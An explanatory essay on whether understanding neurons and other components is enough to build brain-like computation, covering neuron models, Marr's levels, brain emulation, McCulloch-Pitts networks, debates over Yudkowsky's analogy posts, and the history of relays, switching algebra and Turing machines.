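# Whether understanding the brain's components is enough to build brain-like computation

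## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

The brain is a network of cells that pass electrical signals to one another, and researchers have long tried to reproduce its functions by first reproducing its components. Neuroscientists write equations for single nerve cells, engineers build circuits that imitate them, and other groups map the connections between cells or grow living ones in a dish. Many of these projects assume that a machine will do what brains do if its parts are faithful enough. Critics answer that reproducing the parts faithfully does not settle what a system made of them can do.

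Suppose an engineer has as many perfect artificial neurons as she likes, each of which takes in the same signals as a natural nerve cell and gives out the same signals at the same moments. She could presumably use one to replace a dead cell in a living brain, since the brain around it already provides a place for the replacement. It is much less clear whether she could build a new brain, or a machine that sees or talks, because she has no instructions for putting the neurons together.

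A component is a basic working part of a brain or machine, such as an artificial neuron or a transistor. The substrate is the physical material and devices that carry out a computation, here whatever the supplier made the neurons from. Arrangement is everything that determines what a system does other than the type of part: its wiring, connection strengths and other settings. Function is what the system does for the task at hand, described without reference to its parts. The engineer has components and a substrate and wants a function, and the dispute is about how much of the work remains.

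### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues on the mathematics of nerve cells, divides a typical neuron into three working parts. Branching extensions called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. The cell body adds these signals up and, if the total passes a threshold, produces a spike, or action potential, which is a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. A long fibre called the axon carries the spike away. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so they carry information in their number and timing, not their shape.

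The junction between two neurons is a synapse. In the most common kind in vertebrate brains, a spike that reaches the end of the axon triggers the release of a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, into a tiny gap. Receptors on the far side detect the chemical, channels open, and charged particles flow into the receiving cell, which shifts its voltage. An excitatory synapse pushes the voltage towards the threshold, and an inhibitory one pushes it away. A single excitatory input moves the voltage by only about 1 millivolt, while the threshold is 20 to 30 millivolts above the resting level. Gerstner and colleagues therefore estimate that a neuron needs about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short window to fire. In the vertebrate cortex, one neuron often sends its output to more than 10,000 others.

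### A neuron as an equation

The usual mathematical stand-in for all this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which goes back to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. The textbook's section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives it by treating the cell membrane as an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor of capacitance C does, and lets some of it leak away, as a resistor of resistance R does. An input current I therefore splits into a leak, (V − V_rest)/R, and a part that charges the membrane, C dV/dt. Multiplying through by R, and writing τ for the product RC, gives

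τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here V is the voltage across the membrane and V_rest is its resting value. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest, and the second drives it away in proportion to the input. The time constant τ, about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron, sets how quickly the effect of an input fades. With no new input, the voltage's distance from rest shrinks to about 37 per cent of its value every τ milliseconds. The equation alone never produces a spike, so when V reaches the threshold, the modeller records one and resets V to a lower value.

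Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds, the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest, and the voltage resets to rest after each spike. If a steady current makes R I 19 millivolts, the neuron never fires, because the voltage levels off just below the threshold. With R I at 30 millivolts, the voltage reaches the threshold after τ ln 3, or about 11 milliseconds, so the neuron fires roughly 90 times a second.

The integrate-and-fire model leaves out a great deal. It marks the time of a spike but, as Burkitt notes in *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model*, does not include the voltage and conductance changes that drive one. It has a single voltage for the whole cell, so it leaves out the shape of the dendrites, and its synapses do not change strength with experience. Naud and Gerstner describe further gaps in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*. Real neurons adapt, so their firing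 slows under a constant stimulus. A spike can still depress the firing rate ten seconds later, whereas the basic model's reset erases its history at every spike. Some neurons also resonate, responding most to inputs of an intermediate frequency. The threshold is a simplification too, since a brief pulse and a sustained step of current can set off spikes at different voltages. The model also lacks neuromodulators, chemicals that spread across brain regions and change how many cells behave over seconds to minutes.

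Specialists disagree about how much of this detail matters. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, a modern artificial network needs between five and eight layers of units to reach the complexity of one biological neuron. But Naud and Gerstner hold that relating neurons to computation doesn't require every detail of ion flow and protein chemistry, and that a threshold model with modest additions is complete enough to match real cells. The engineer's perfect neuron avoids this dispute because it is defined to include whatever details matter. Even so, a supply of perfect neurons may leave out other parts the brain needs for computation. Gerstner and colleagues pass over glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, as not directly involved in information processing, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*,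 a survey of attempts to model whole brains, count glia among the features whose importance is poorly understood.

### Marr's three levels

The best-known answer to what it would take to understand a machine made of such parts comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s. He explains it using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision.

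The top level describes what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, splitting them into two piles and paying for each should not change it either, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition. This account does not depend on how anyone writes the numbers down or what the register is made of.

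Below that is the level of representation and algorithm, which covers the form of the numbers and the procedure for combining them. A register might add decimal digits from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. Binary digits or Roman numerals would require a different procedure but produce the same bill. The lowest level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses using a standard method that cannot lose.

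Marr thought neuroscience had concentrated too much on the lowest level, the physical hardware. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". He argued that we have to understand aerodynamics before the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense. He still thought the hardware mattered. In his account, the three levels are loosely coupled, and a given substrate suits some procedures better than others. A brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as cells, which favours parallel methods, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, which favours serial ones. He also attributed some facts about vision, such as the afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb, mainly to the physical mechanism. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe the relevance of the physical level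 as generally uncontested, and say that philosophers argue about the two levels above it.

### Enough for what?

Whether understanding the components is "enough" depends on the goal, and people in this debate have at least three in mind: explaining a brain, copying a particular brain, and building a new system with the abilities of a brain. It is possible to achieve one of these without another, as with a mechanical cash register. A patient mechanic could copy the register gear by gear without knowing any arithmetic. Someone who knows arithmetic could explain why it gives the right totals without being able to cut a gear. An electronics firm could build a better adding machine without ever opening the original.

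Marr held that anyone who really knew how the brain detects an edge should be able to program a computer to do it, and he applied this test of explanation to his own work. His 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a region involved in learning movements, proposed that each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He later concluded that even if the theory was right, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. It suggested that the arm would need a large and simple memory, but not why or what the memory should contain. He made the same criticism of the discovery of brain cells that respond to the sight of a hand, since it did not enable anyone to program a hand-detector. In the closing dialogue of *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained of researchers who were so taken with mechanisms that they wrongly believed they understood them well enough "to build machinery".

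Copying a brain has a different standard of success. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning one brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. It treats knowing how a piece of brain is organised and responds to signals as logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. It also distinguishes emulation from simulation mathematically. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and that its output is g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state and its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that it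 produces its outputs by the same internal process.

Applied exactly, this definition may be too strict for any model of a brain to meet. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the outputs diverge, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

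Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. The web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, counts a model as a minimal brain emulation only if it includes nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, distinguishes types of cell, represents each neuron in at least as much detail as the equation above, and runs at the time scale of spikes. A model can meet all these requirements and still be inaccurate.

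Those who want to build something new can ignore much of this. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that work on AI is "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would borrow the brain's methods, stays closer to biology in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Byrnes thinks the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are, for practical purposes, inscrutable. A builder who could copy the brain's way of learning would not have to decipher them, much as an engineer can train a network to recognise images without being able to interpret what it has learned.

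### What could be added to the parts

Besides the neurons, the engineer could ask for their numbers, wiring and parameters, a body with surroundings to act in, and a learning rule.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion, about three times as many as a human, so neuron count alone is a poor guide to ability.

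Wiring is the pattern of which neurons connect to which. A map of it is called a connectome, and usually also gives the number of synapses between each pair of cells. Researchers have completed one for the adult fruit fly. Parameters are the numbers that even an exact map leaves out: the strength of each synapse, the delay along each fibre and the threshold of each cell. They make a large difference even when the wiring stays the same. If a neuron needs 30 spikes of 1 millivolt each to fire, doubling the strength of its synapses reduces that number to about 15.

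The case for a body and surroundings is clearest in small animals. Marr, drawing on work by Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio, describes how a housefly lands when its visual field expands fast enough, as it does when a surface looms. Power to the wings cuts off when the fly's feet touch down and returns when it jumps and the feet lose contact, so part of the control loop runs through the legs and the floor. The fly's pursuit system is tuned to another fly a few inches away. An elephant a hundred yards off can look the same size, and the fly will try to intercept it on a course that cannot succeed. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a brain emulation would need only some parts of the body, and they list this as an assumption that experiments with emulations could test.

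The last addition is a learning rule, which determines how connection strengths change with experience. In the classic example, proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, use strengthens a pathway between neurons and disuse weakens it. A learning rule differs from the other four additions because it can produce some of them. An engineer who does not know the right parameters might let the system find them, if it has something to learn from.

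### Three senses of "brain-like"

"Brain-like" can describe a system's parts, activity or abilities. Neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, is brain-like in its parts, regardless of what the chips can do. A model is brain-like in its activity if it shows patterns found in brains, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. Sandberg and Bostrom use this general kind of activity as the criterion for a "functional brain emulation", which they rank below a model with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species.

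An artificial system can resemble the brain in its activity or abilities without resembling it in its parts. Quanta Magazine reports that Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT found that artificial networks and the human brain process sentences in similar ways, although the networks consist of little more than linear algebra. Artificial networks have also beaten the human world champions at chess and Go without faithful models of neurons. Anyone who promises to build a thinking machine by starting with such models needs some further reason to expect that similar parts will produce similar abilities.

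## The argument that parts do not fix what the whole does

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk given at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann split the study of the nervous system into two problems: how each elementary unit functions, which physiologists and chemists could work out, and how the units combine to produce the behaviour of the whole, which mathematicians and logicians could work out. He took the units as given, treating each neuron as a black box that produces a definite response to a definite stimulus, and asked what one could build from them. The engineer with an unlimited supply of perfect neurons still faces the second problem, which von Neumann called "important and difficult".

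### The premises

The argument that knowing the units leaves most of this work undone runs as follows.

1. Components of one type can make up systems that do many different things, depending on their arrangement.
2. The number of possible arrangements is enormous for a system of any interesting size.
3. A description of the component does not indicate which arrangement performs a given task.
4. So a builder who knows only the components does not know how to build a system that performs the task.

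The argument is about what a builder can learn from the parts alone. It does not imply that brains have powers beyond those of neurons in a particular arrangement. Anyone who knows the wiring, the current activity of every unit and the incoming signals can compute what a network of simple units will do next. The components still matter, since no arrangement of house bricks will add two numbers.

The claim that a component gives no hint of its proper arrangement is more likely to be true of artificial neurons than of living ones, which can have clues that artificial neurons lack. A living neuron contains the genome that helped direct the growth of the brain around it. Some cells also have properties that indicate part of their function, such as the light sensitivity of certain cells in the eye.

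### A worked example with threshold units

The simplest units that show all this come from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. The paper reduces the neuron to a unit that either fires or stays silent. Time moves in steps, each as long as the delay at one synapse. A unit fires if, one step earlier, enough of its excitatory inputs were active to reach its threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs was. Unlike the integrate-and-fire neuron, it has no voltage that builds up or leaks away.

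A unit with two excitatory inputs, each counting 1 towards its threshold, can compute either OR or AND. It computes OR at a threshold of 1, because it fires if at least one input is active, and AND at a threshold of 2, because it fires only if both are. The type of part and the connections are the same in both cases, and only the threshold differs.

No single unit of this kind can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which requires firing if exactly one of the inputs is active. When A is silent, a signal from B must make the unit fire, so B must excite it. When A is active, a signal from B must stop the unit from firing, so B must inhibit it. But if B inhibits the unit at all, the unit can never fire while B is active.

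Three units in two layers can detect when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is active. A excites one unit in the middle layer and B inhibits it, so it fires for "A and not B". The other middle unit has the reverse connections and fires for "B and not A". Both excite an output unit, and all three units have a threshold of 1. The answer appears two steps after the inputs arrive.

| A | B | One unit, threshold 1 (OR) | One unit, threshold 2 (AND) | Three units in two layers (XOR) |
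|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A loop adds memory to a network. If a unit of threshold 1 has an excitatory connection back to itself, one pulse from outside makes it fire, and its own output makes it fire again at each step until an inhibitory pulse stops it. The unit stores one bit, which records whether a pulse has arrived since the last reset but not when it arrived. McCulloch and Pitts saw this missing timing as a general consequence of loops, which make a network's reference to past events indefinite.

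Someone could know everything about such a unit without having thought of any of these circuits. Once somebody has drawn the XOR circuit, the unit's rule is enough to check that it works.

Different parts can also do the same job. McCulloch and Pitts proved that inhibition which only raises a neuron's threshold can replace inhibition which blocks firing outright, if one rewires the network and accepts a change in timing. They also showed that a fixed network with loops can replace one whose synapses change with experience. They offered this second equivalence only as a mathematical convenience, and regarded real learning as a lasting physical change. In the discussion of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, which concerns recent fly simulations, one contributor conjectures that neurons become more interchangeable as their number grows, so that behaviour depends more on the wiring.

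### How many arrangements there are

An engineer connecting 302 threshold units, the number of neurons in the common form of *C. elegans*, would have 302 × 301, or 90,902, decisions to make, because a connection from one unit to another is separate from a connection back. If each connection can be absent, excitatory or inhibitory, there are 3^90,902 possible wirings, or about 10^43,371, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible designs would be larger if it included self-connections, thresholds and differences in strength.

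Numbers like this are easy to misuse. *Counting Arguments and AI* traces the misuse to creationist arguments against evolution. Creationists count the possible states of something, such as the sequences a protein could have, argue that a vanishingly small fraction of them work, and conclude that nobody could find a working one by chance. The essay notes that people have used the same kind of argument to claim that things in AI cannot work when they do.

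The count of wirings is open to the same criticism, because it doesn't show how many of them are useful. If one in a million performed the task, a computer would soon find one by guessing, however large the total. Many wirings also behave identically. A unit with no excitatory input never fires, so its 301 outgoing connections can be set in any of 3^301 ways, more than 10^143, without changing what the network does. McCulloch and Pitts noted that an indefinite number of differently shaped networks can realise any function their theory covers. This helps a builder, who needs only one of them, but not someone who wants to copy a particular brain.

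A search does not have to guess blindly, either. In the XOR task, an output unit that never fires gives the right answer for two of the four input pairs. With one of the middle units in place, the circuit gets three right, and with both it gets all four. A procedure that tries changes and keeps the ones that raise the score could therefore build the circuit in stages, which can take far fewer trials than blind guessing. If each of the 90,902 connections affected the score independently of the rest, three trials per connection would be enough to set them all, for a total of fewer than 273,000. Real connections interact, and some changes help only in combination, so most problems lie somewhere between this case and blind guessing.

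Recording one three-way decision takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so a complete record of one wiring needs about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, which would fit in a short text file. The number of possible wirings therefore does not show that a working arrangement is out of reach. But a description of the unit does not contain these 18 kilobytes, and the builder has to get up to that much information from a theory of the task, a map of an existing brain, or trial and improvement.

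### From a description to a network

McCulloch and Pitts had a method for deriving the arrangement of cells from a description of the task, which they illustrated with an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels only cold. Suppose the skin has one receptor for heat and another for cold. They first stated what the network should do. A "heat" cell should fire if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. A "cold" cell should fire if the cold receptor fired at each of the last two steps.

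They then translated the statement piece by piece into a network of four units, starting with the innermost part. One unit repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. An AND unit combines the delayed and current signals to detect lasting cold. An AND-NOT unit detects cold that has just stopped, and an OR unit combines that unit's signal with the heat receptor's. The same procedure works for any statement about which inputs fired how many steps ago, as long as the statement uses only a limited stretch of the past and does not require the network to fire when no input has fired.

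Von Neumann concluded from this work that a suitable finite network can realise any behaviour that someone can describe "completely and unambiguously" in words. People had often claimed that some functions of the human nervous system were too complicated for any mechanism. He thought the theorem refuted this claim, because anyone who could specify such a function exactly would have shown that a network could perform it.

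Taken literally, this claim is too strong. One sentence can completely describe the task of checking whether every opening bracket in a text of any length has a matching closing bracket. But a network of N threshold units has at most 2^N states, so it cannot keep track of the open brackets if they are nested deeply enough. McCulloch and Pitts had stated more carefully that a network with loops can compute some of the numbers that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited tape) can, but needs an external tape to compute them all. In 1951 the logician Stephen Kleene showed in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* that such a network can respond to exactly the class of events that computer scientists now call regular, roughly the patterns that a fixed amount of memory can track. Brains have limited memory too, so the correction does little to weaken von Neumann's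 point about them.

He saw two further problems himself. One was that a network may exist in principle but be too large to fit inside a skull. A circuit that gives a yes-or-no answer to 18 yes-or-no inputs has 2^18, or 262,144, possible input patterns. Each task assigns a yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^262,144 different tasks, or about 10^78,913. This is far more than the 10^43,371 wirings of 302 units, even if the thresholds can be chosen freely. Nearly all of these tasks therefore need a larger circuit, and the ones that brains perform must belong to the small minority that need relatively few units.

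The other problem was whether anyone could write the description. Von Neumann's example was recognising triangles. A triangle with straight, complete sides is easy to specify, but one can then add triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps, and triangles that appear only as a patch of shading. As the list gets longer, its limits become less clear. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of recognising similar shapes, which is itself a tiny part of what he called visual analogy. Nobody could say whether a full definition would take thousands of volumes or millions. He suggested that the "connection pattern of the visual brain" might be the simplest definition.

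If von Neumann was right about vision, the method McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943 is of little use for building a visual system. It turns a specification into wiring, but the shortest specification of vision may be the wiring itself. This possibility also poses a problem for Marr, who wanted a theory of the task before an account of the hardware, because such a theory could be longer than a description of the circuit it explains. Von Neumann suggested this only as a possibility. He still believed that understanding the nervous system required a new logical theory, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could build automata much more complex than those of his day without one.

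### Yudkowsky's attack on analogy

Sixty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, criticized a different step in the reasoning. His November 2008 blog post "Failure by Analogy" is about the inference that a machine will be intelligent because it is similar to a brain and brains are intelligent. He compared this to the reasoning of an alchemist who coats lead with something yellow because gold is yellow.

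Yudkowsky proposed testing such arguments by asking how surprised one would have a right to be if the prediction failed. Astronomers who have tracked Mercury for centuries and have a well-confirmed theory of its motion could be astonished if it turned up in the orbit of Mars. Someone who expected house prices to rise because they had not fallen for twenty years would not have the same right to be surprised. Yudkowsky compared hopes for artificial neural networks to the house-price prediction. He argued that the standard networks of the time shared little with biology beyond a web of connections, which an earthworm's brain also has, so the resemblance gives no reason to expect a human's abilities rather than a worm's. Perhaps brains owe their abilities to the long selection that shaped their design, and consist of neurons only because nothing better was available to evolution.

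He accepted some uses of analogy. A person who has crossed one river on a fallen log can reasonably try another log at the next river. Mathematicians use analogies to guess at theorems, but then they prove them. If the inner workings of two systems match closely enough, one can almost deduce how one system behaves from how the other does, although a single difference may make the deduction wrong. He objected to confidence based on resemblance alone. The Wright brothers had looked at birds, but by his account they did not refer to birds when they calculated that the aeroplane would fly.

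That example is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky made it seem. A later critic pointed out that the brothers' main innovation was a way of steering by twisting the wings, which the critic traced directly to birds, and that they relied more on wind-tunnel tests than on theory. A defender replied that the brothers could have copied the idea from birds and still got their confidence in it from tests. Both can be right, and together they explain the use of analogy better than the original post did. Analogy often suggests good designs to try, but they still have to be tested. In the comments on a related post, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, a reader objected that Yudkowsky dismissed as surface similarity what others had meant as abstraction, the deliberate choice of the features that matter. His argument has no rule for telling the two apart in advance, and the central question about neural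 networks was which of the two their resemblance to the brain was.

In a follow-up, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- buy as much computing power as a brain has and run the best available neural network algorithms on it
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- feed a computer a huge number of common-sense facts
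- duplicate the brain part by part from detailed scans
- evolve an intelligence by simulated natural selection

He granted that duplication and evolution would eventually work, given enough time and resources, but he complained that all five let people avoid the real problem. Like Marr, he used flight as an example. Someone who knows only that birds somehow fly, and has no concept of lift, will find it hard to build a flying machine. One commenter answered that some systems may be a mass of details that nobody can master through a single insight, a worry close to von Neumann's about vision.

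### Did neural networks prove him wrong?

Large neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems, and their builders did not first work out a theory of intelligence. In 2023, commenters on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argued about whether this refuted the 2008 posts.

Yudkowsky's critics read the posts as a failed forecast. He had granted that two of the five shortcuts, duplication and evolution, would eventually work, but he had not granted this for neural networks on powerful computers. In another post from the same period, he wrote that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that no particular conclusion followed from this alone. The critics also attacked the claim about lift, pointing out that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke held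 it up. The brothers had seen many things float and glide, and they could test and adjust their design despite their false theory. One participant went further and argued that people had been right to base their optimism about neural networks on the brain.

The defenders replied that Yudkowsky had criticized a reason for believing in neural networks, not the technology itself. A conclusion can be true even if most of its believers have bad reasons. When the enthusiast in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* praised neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood, Yudkowsky did not deny that they solved problems. He answered that not knowing how one's AI works is bad. The defenders also argued that large language models succeed because an automatic procedure adjusts their connection strengths until they predict a great deal of text well, not because they resemble brains. One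 defender wrote that the network behind GPT-4 would not become competent across many fields if it were trained only on chess.

The defenders have the stronger case on the inference itself. The chess example makes the same point as the OR and AND unit on a larger scale, since the same parts produce different abilities when their settings differ. Untrained units do nothing useful, however many there are, and a training procedure turned them into working systems by finding the settings. So the success of neural networks fits the premises of the argument about parts.

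The critics are right about the forecast in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which expresses strong doubt that anyone would get far without insight into how intelligence works. Builders got very far with little of it. Some participants answered that the builders understood more than outsiders assumed, at least about how networks learn. They may be right, but that understanding isn't the step-by-step account of intelligence that Yudkowsky was asking for. If one reads the posts as a prediction, his mistake was to treat understanding as almost the only practical source of a good arrangement of parts.

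The brain analogy also gave a sensible reason to explore large networks of fairly simple units, since brains show that such networks can be intelligent when arranged the right way. It did not guarantee that anyone would find that arrangement.

### An unanswered challenge

One commenter on "Failure by Analogy" argued that researchers already understood how neurons process information in several places, including the retina and the auditory cortex, and that simulations of these areas had behaved as expected. The commenter concluded that a precise enough simulation of a whole brain should be intelligent, just as a precise enough simulation of a bird would fly.

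In reply, the commenter accepted that copying a brain would work eventually, but asked whether any neural circuit had ever reproduced a useful biological function for researchers who had studied its individual neurons very accurately without understanding how it worked at the higher level. The commenter doubted it, but was willing to be corrected. The obvious candidate was a running robot that Yudkowsky had described in an earlier post. Its controller imitated biology with about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation. But the robot did not qualify, because its builders knew how the network produced the running.

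Simulations of the retina do not settle the question either, because researchers already know a good deal about how its cells connect and what the eye is for, and can use that knowledge to judge and correct their models. A network trained to recognise pictures does not qualify because training supplies the arrangement of its neurons, which need not be accurate models of real ones. A model that follows a brain's wiring map would not strictly meet the challenge, because its builders would have studied the connections as well as the cells. It could still show that builders do not need to understand the brain's function, provided that the model performs a task and does not merely produce activity that looks right.

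## What relays, valves and transistors show about parts and function

The history of computing is the usual example of people having suitable components long before they knew how to arrange them. Relays, valves and transistors each let a small signal control a larger one. A relay is an electromagnet that opens or closes a switch in a separate circuit. A triode valve is an evacuated glass tube in which the voltage on a wire grid controls the current flowing from a hot filament to a metal plate. A transistor provides the same kind of control inside a solid semiconductor.

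Engineers had relays for about a century, and valves for nearly forty years, before they built programmable machines from them. Joseph Henry invented the relay in 1835, according to Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Henry* (2021), and it made Samuel Morse's telegraph possible. Engineers first built programmable machines from relays in about 1940. Lee de Forest applied for a patent on an early three-electrode valve on 25 October 1906, the date given in IEEE's *Lee de Forest Audion* (2023), and soon afterwards, in late 1906, he added the grid to make the triode. A team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, between 1943 and 1945.

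The delay alone is weak evidence, because the early valves were poor. De Forest's first grid valve amplified signals only slightly, according to United States Early Radio History, and manufacturers made the early ones by hand. ENIAC also needed the US Army's wartime money. Relays are better evidence, since they were already running automatic telephone exchanges by the 1930s. The strongest evidence is that people had to add other things to the components to get a computer, and little of what they added came from understanding the components better. De Forest himself was unsure how his valve amplified a signal, according to Linda Hall Library's *Lee de Forest*.

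### Shannon's algebra of switches

Engineers who designed relay circuits had to connect the contacts so that current would flow only under the right conditions. They could usually do this by trial and error, meeting one requirement and then adding contacts for the next. The resulting circuit was seldom the simplest possible, and it often contained unintended current paths.

Claude Shannon worked out a better method in his master's thesis at MIT, which History of Information dates to 10 August 1937. The published version, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (Shannon, 1938), gives every circuit between two points a value of 0 if it is closed, so that current can pass, and 1 if it is open. X + Y stands for two circuits in series, which are open if either one is. XY stands for two circuits in parallel, which are open only if both are. X′ is a contact that is open when X is closed,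 and vice versa. Shannon showed that these symbols obey the same rules as George Boole's algebra of logic.

One of his examples is a circuit with 13 contacts, controlled by six relays or switches:

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

W is in series with everything else, so the rest of the circuit matters only when W is closed. W′ is then open. An open contact in parallel with X + Y has no effect, so it can go. The branch S + W′ + Z can never conduct, so it can go too. That leaves

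W + X + Y + (X + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

X and Y are now in series with the rest, which therefore matters only when both are closed. Plain wire can replace them wherever they appear a second time:

W + X + Y + Z(Z′ + S′V)

Z′ is also unnecessary. If Z is closed, current passes through Z, and if Z is open, Z′ is closed and might as well be wire. The final circuit is

W + X + Y + ZS′V

The circuit has six contacts, and it conducts when W, X and Y are all closed and at least one of Z, S′ and V is closed. It behaves the same as the original circuit for all 64 settings of the six switches.

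Nothing in this derivation depends on magnets or springs. Someone could know every physical detail of a relay and still not see that seven of the contacts were unnecessary. Shannon also showed how to write a circuit for any switching function, given what it should do in each case. McCulloch and Pitts did something similar for idealised neurons five years later.

The algebra took a while to become useful in practice. It treated relays as switching instantly, but real relays don't, so designers had to handle delays separately. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, found that Shannon's work was not isolated and that engineers were slow to absorb it. At first they could use it in only a few situations, alongside other techniques and their own know-how. It became more generally useful once they had standard situations to apply it to. Part of the reason the algebra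 fitted the hardware is that people built the hardware to suit it.

### Circuits that remember and count

The circuit in Shannon's example has no memory, since whether it conducts depends only on the present position of its switches. A valve circuit with memory already existed. William Eccles and Frank Jordan, two physicists in London, had designed it for radio and applied for a patent on 21 June 1918. It connects two valves so that each one, while conducting, keeps the other off. IEEE Spectrum's *Re-creating the First Flip-Flop* (2018) describes how a brief signal that turns off one valve turns on the second, which then holds the first off until another signal arrives. The circuit therefore stores one bit, as the looped threshold unit does.

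Physicists developed valve counting circuits to count particles. One photographic method used 400 feet of paper for 40 minutes of observations. In 1930 Eryl Wynn-Williams, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory, connected several thyratrons, a kind of gas-filled valve, in a ring. The Centre for Computing History's *Eryl Wynn-Williams* explains that only one could conduct at a time and successive pulses activated them in turn. By 1932 he had a "scale-of-two" counter, according to *The Advent of Electronic Computers* by Atanasoff, Michie and colleagues.

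A binary counter can be a chain of two-state circuits. Each stage changes state whenever it receives a pulse, and passes every second pulse to the next stage. Two stages count to four before starting again, three to eight and four to sixteen, so a decimal digit needs at least four stages. IBM's 604 calculator did its arithmetic with decimal counters made from two-state circuits, which IBM packaged as plug-in modules. *Energizing a vacuum-tube flip-flop module from a 1948 IBM system* (2026) describes one of these modules.

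These inventions are some evidence against the claim that a component gives no hint of how it should be arranged. Eccles, Jordan and Wynn-Williams knew valves well, which presumably helped them find useful circuits with a few valves. But ENIAC had about 18,000 valves, and knowing how one valve works helps much less in arranging that many.

### One machine for many tasks

A counter can only count, but *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) described a machine that could do the work of any other machine of its kind. Turing was trying to settle a question in mathematical logic and had no plans to build the machine.

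A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. It scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately, with a blank square after each, and needs only four rules. Under the first rule, a machine in state 1 on a blank square prints 0, moves right and enters state 2.

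Turing then devised a code for the rules. The first rule becomes DADDCRDAA, where DA is state 1, D a blank, DC the symbol 0, R a move to the right and DAA state 2. He encoded the whole machine as a single 47-digit number by replacing each letter and separator with a digit. Rules written as a string of symbols can go on a tape for another machine to read. Turing designed a universal machine that looks up the rules on its tape at each step and carries them out. If its tape starts with the code for the machine that prints 0s and 1s, it computes the same sequence.

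Changing the function of one of Shannon's circuits requires rewiring it. A universal machine keeps the same wiring whatever it computes, and the arrangement that determines its function is in the symbols on its tape. Someone who knew all its parts and connections but had not read the tape could not tell what it would compute.

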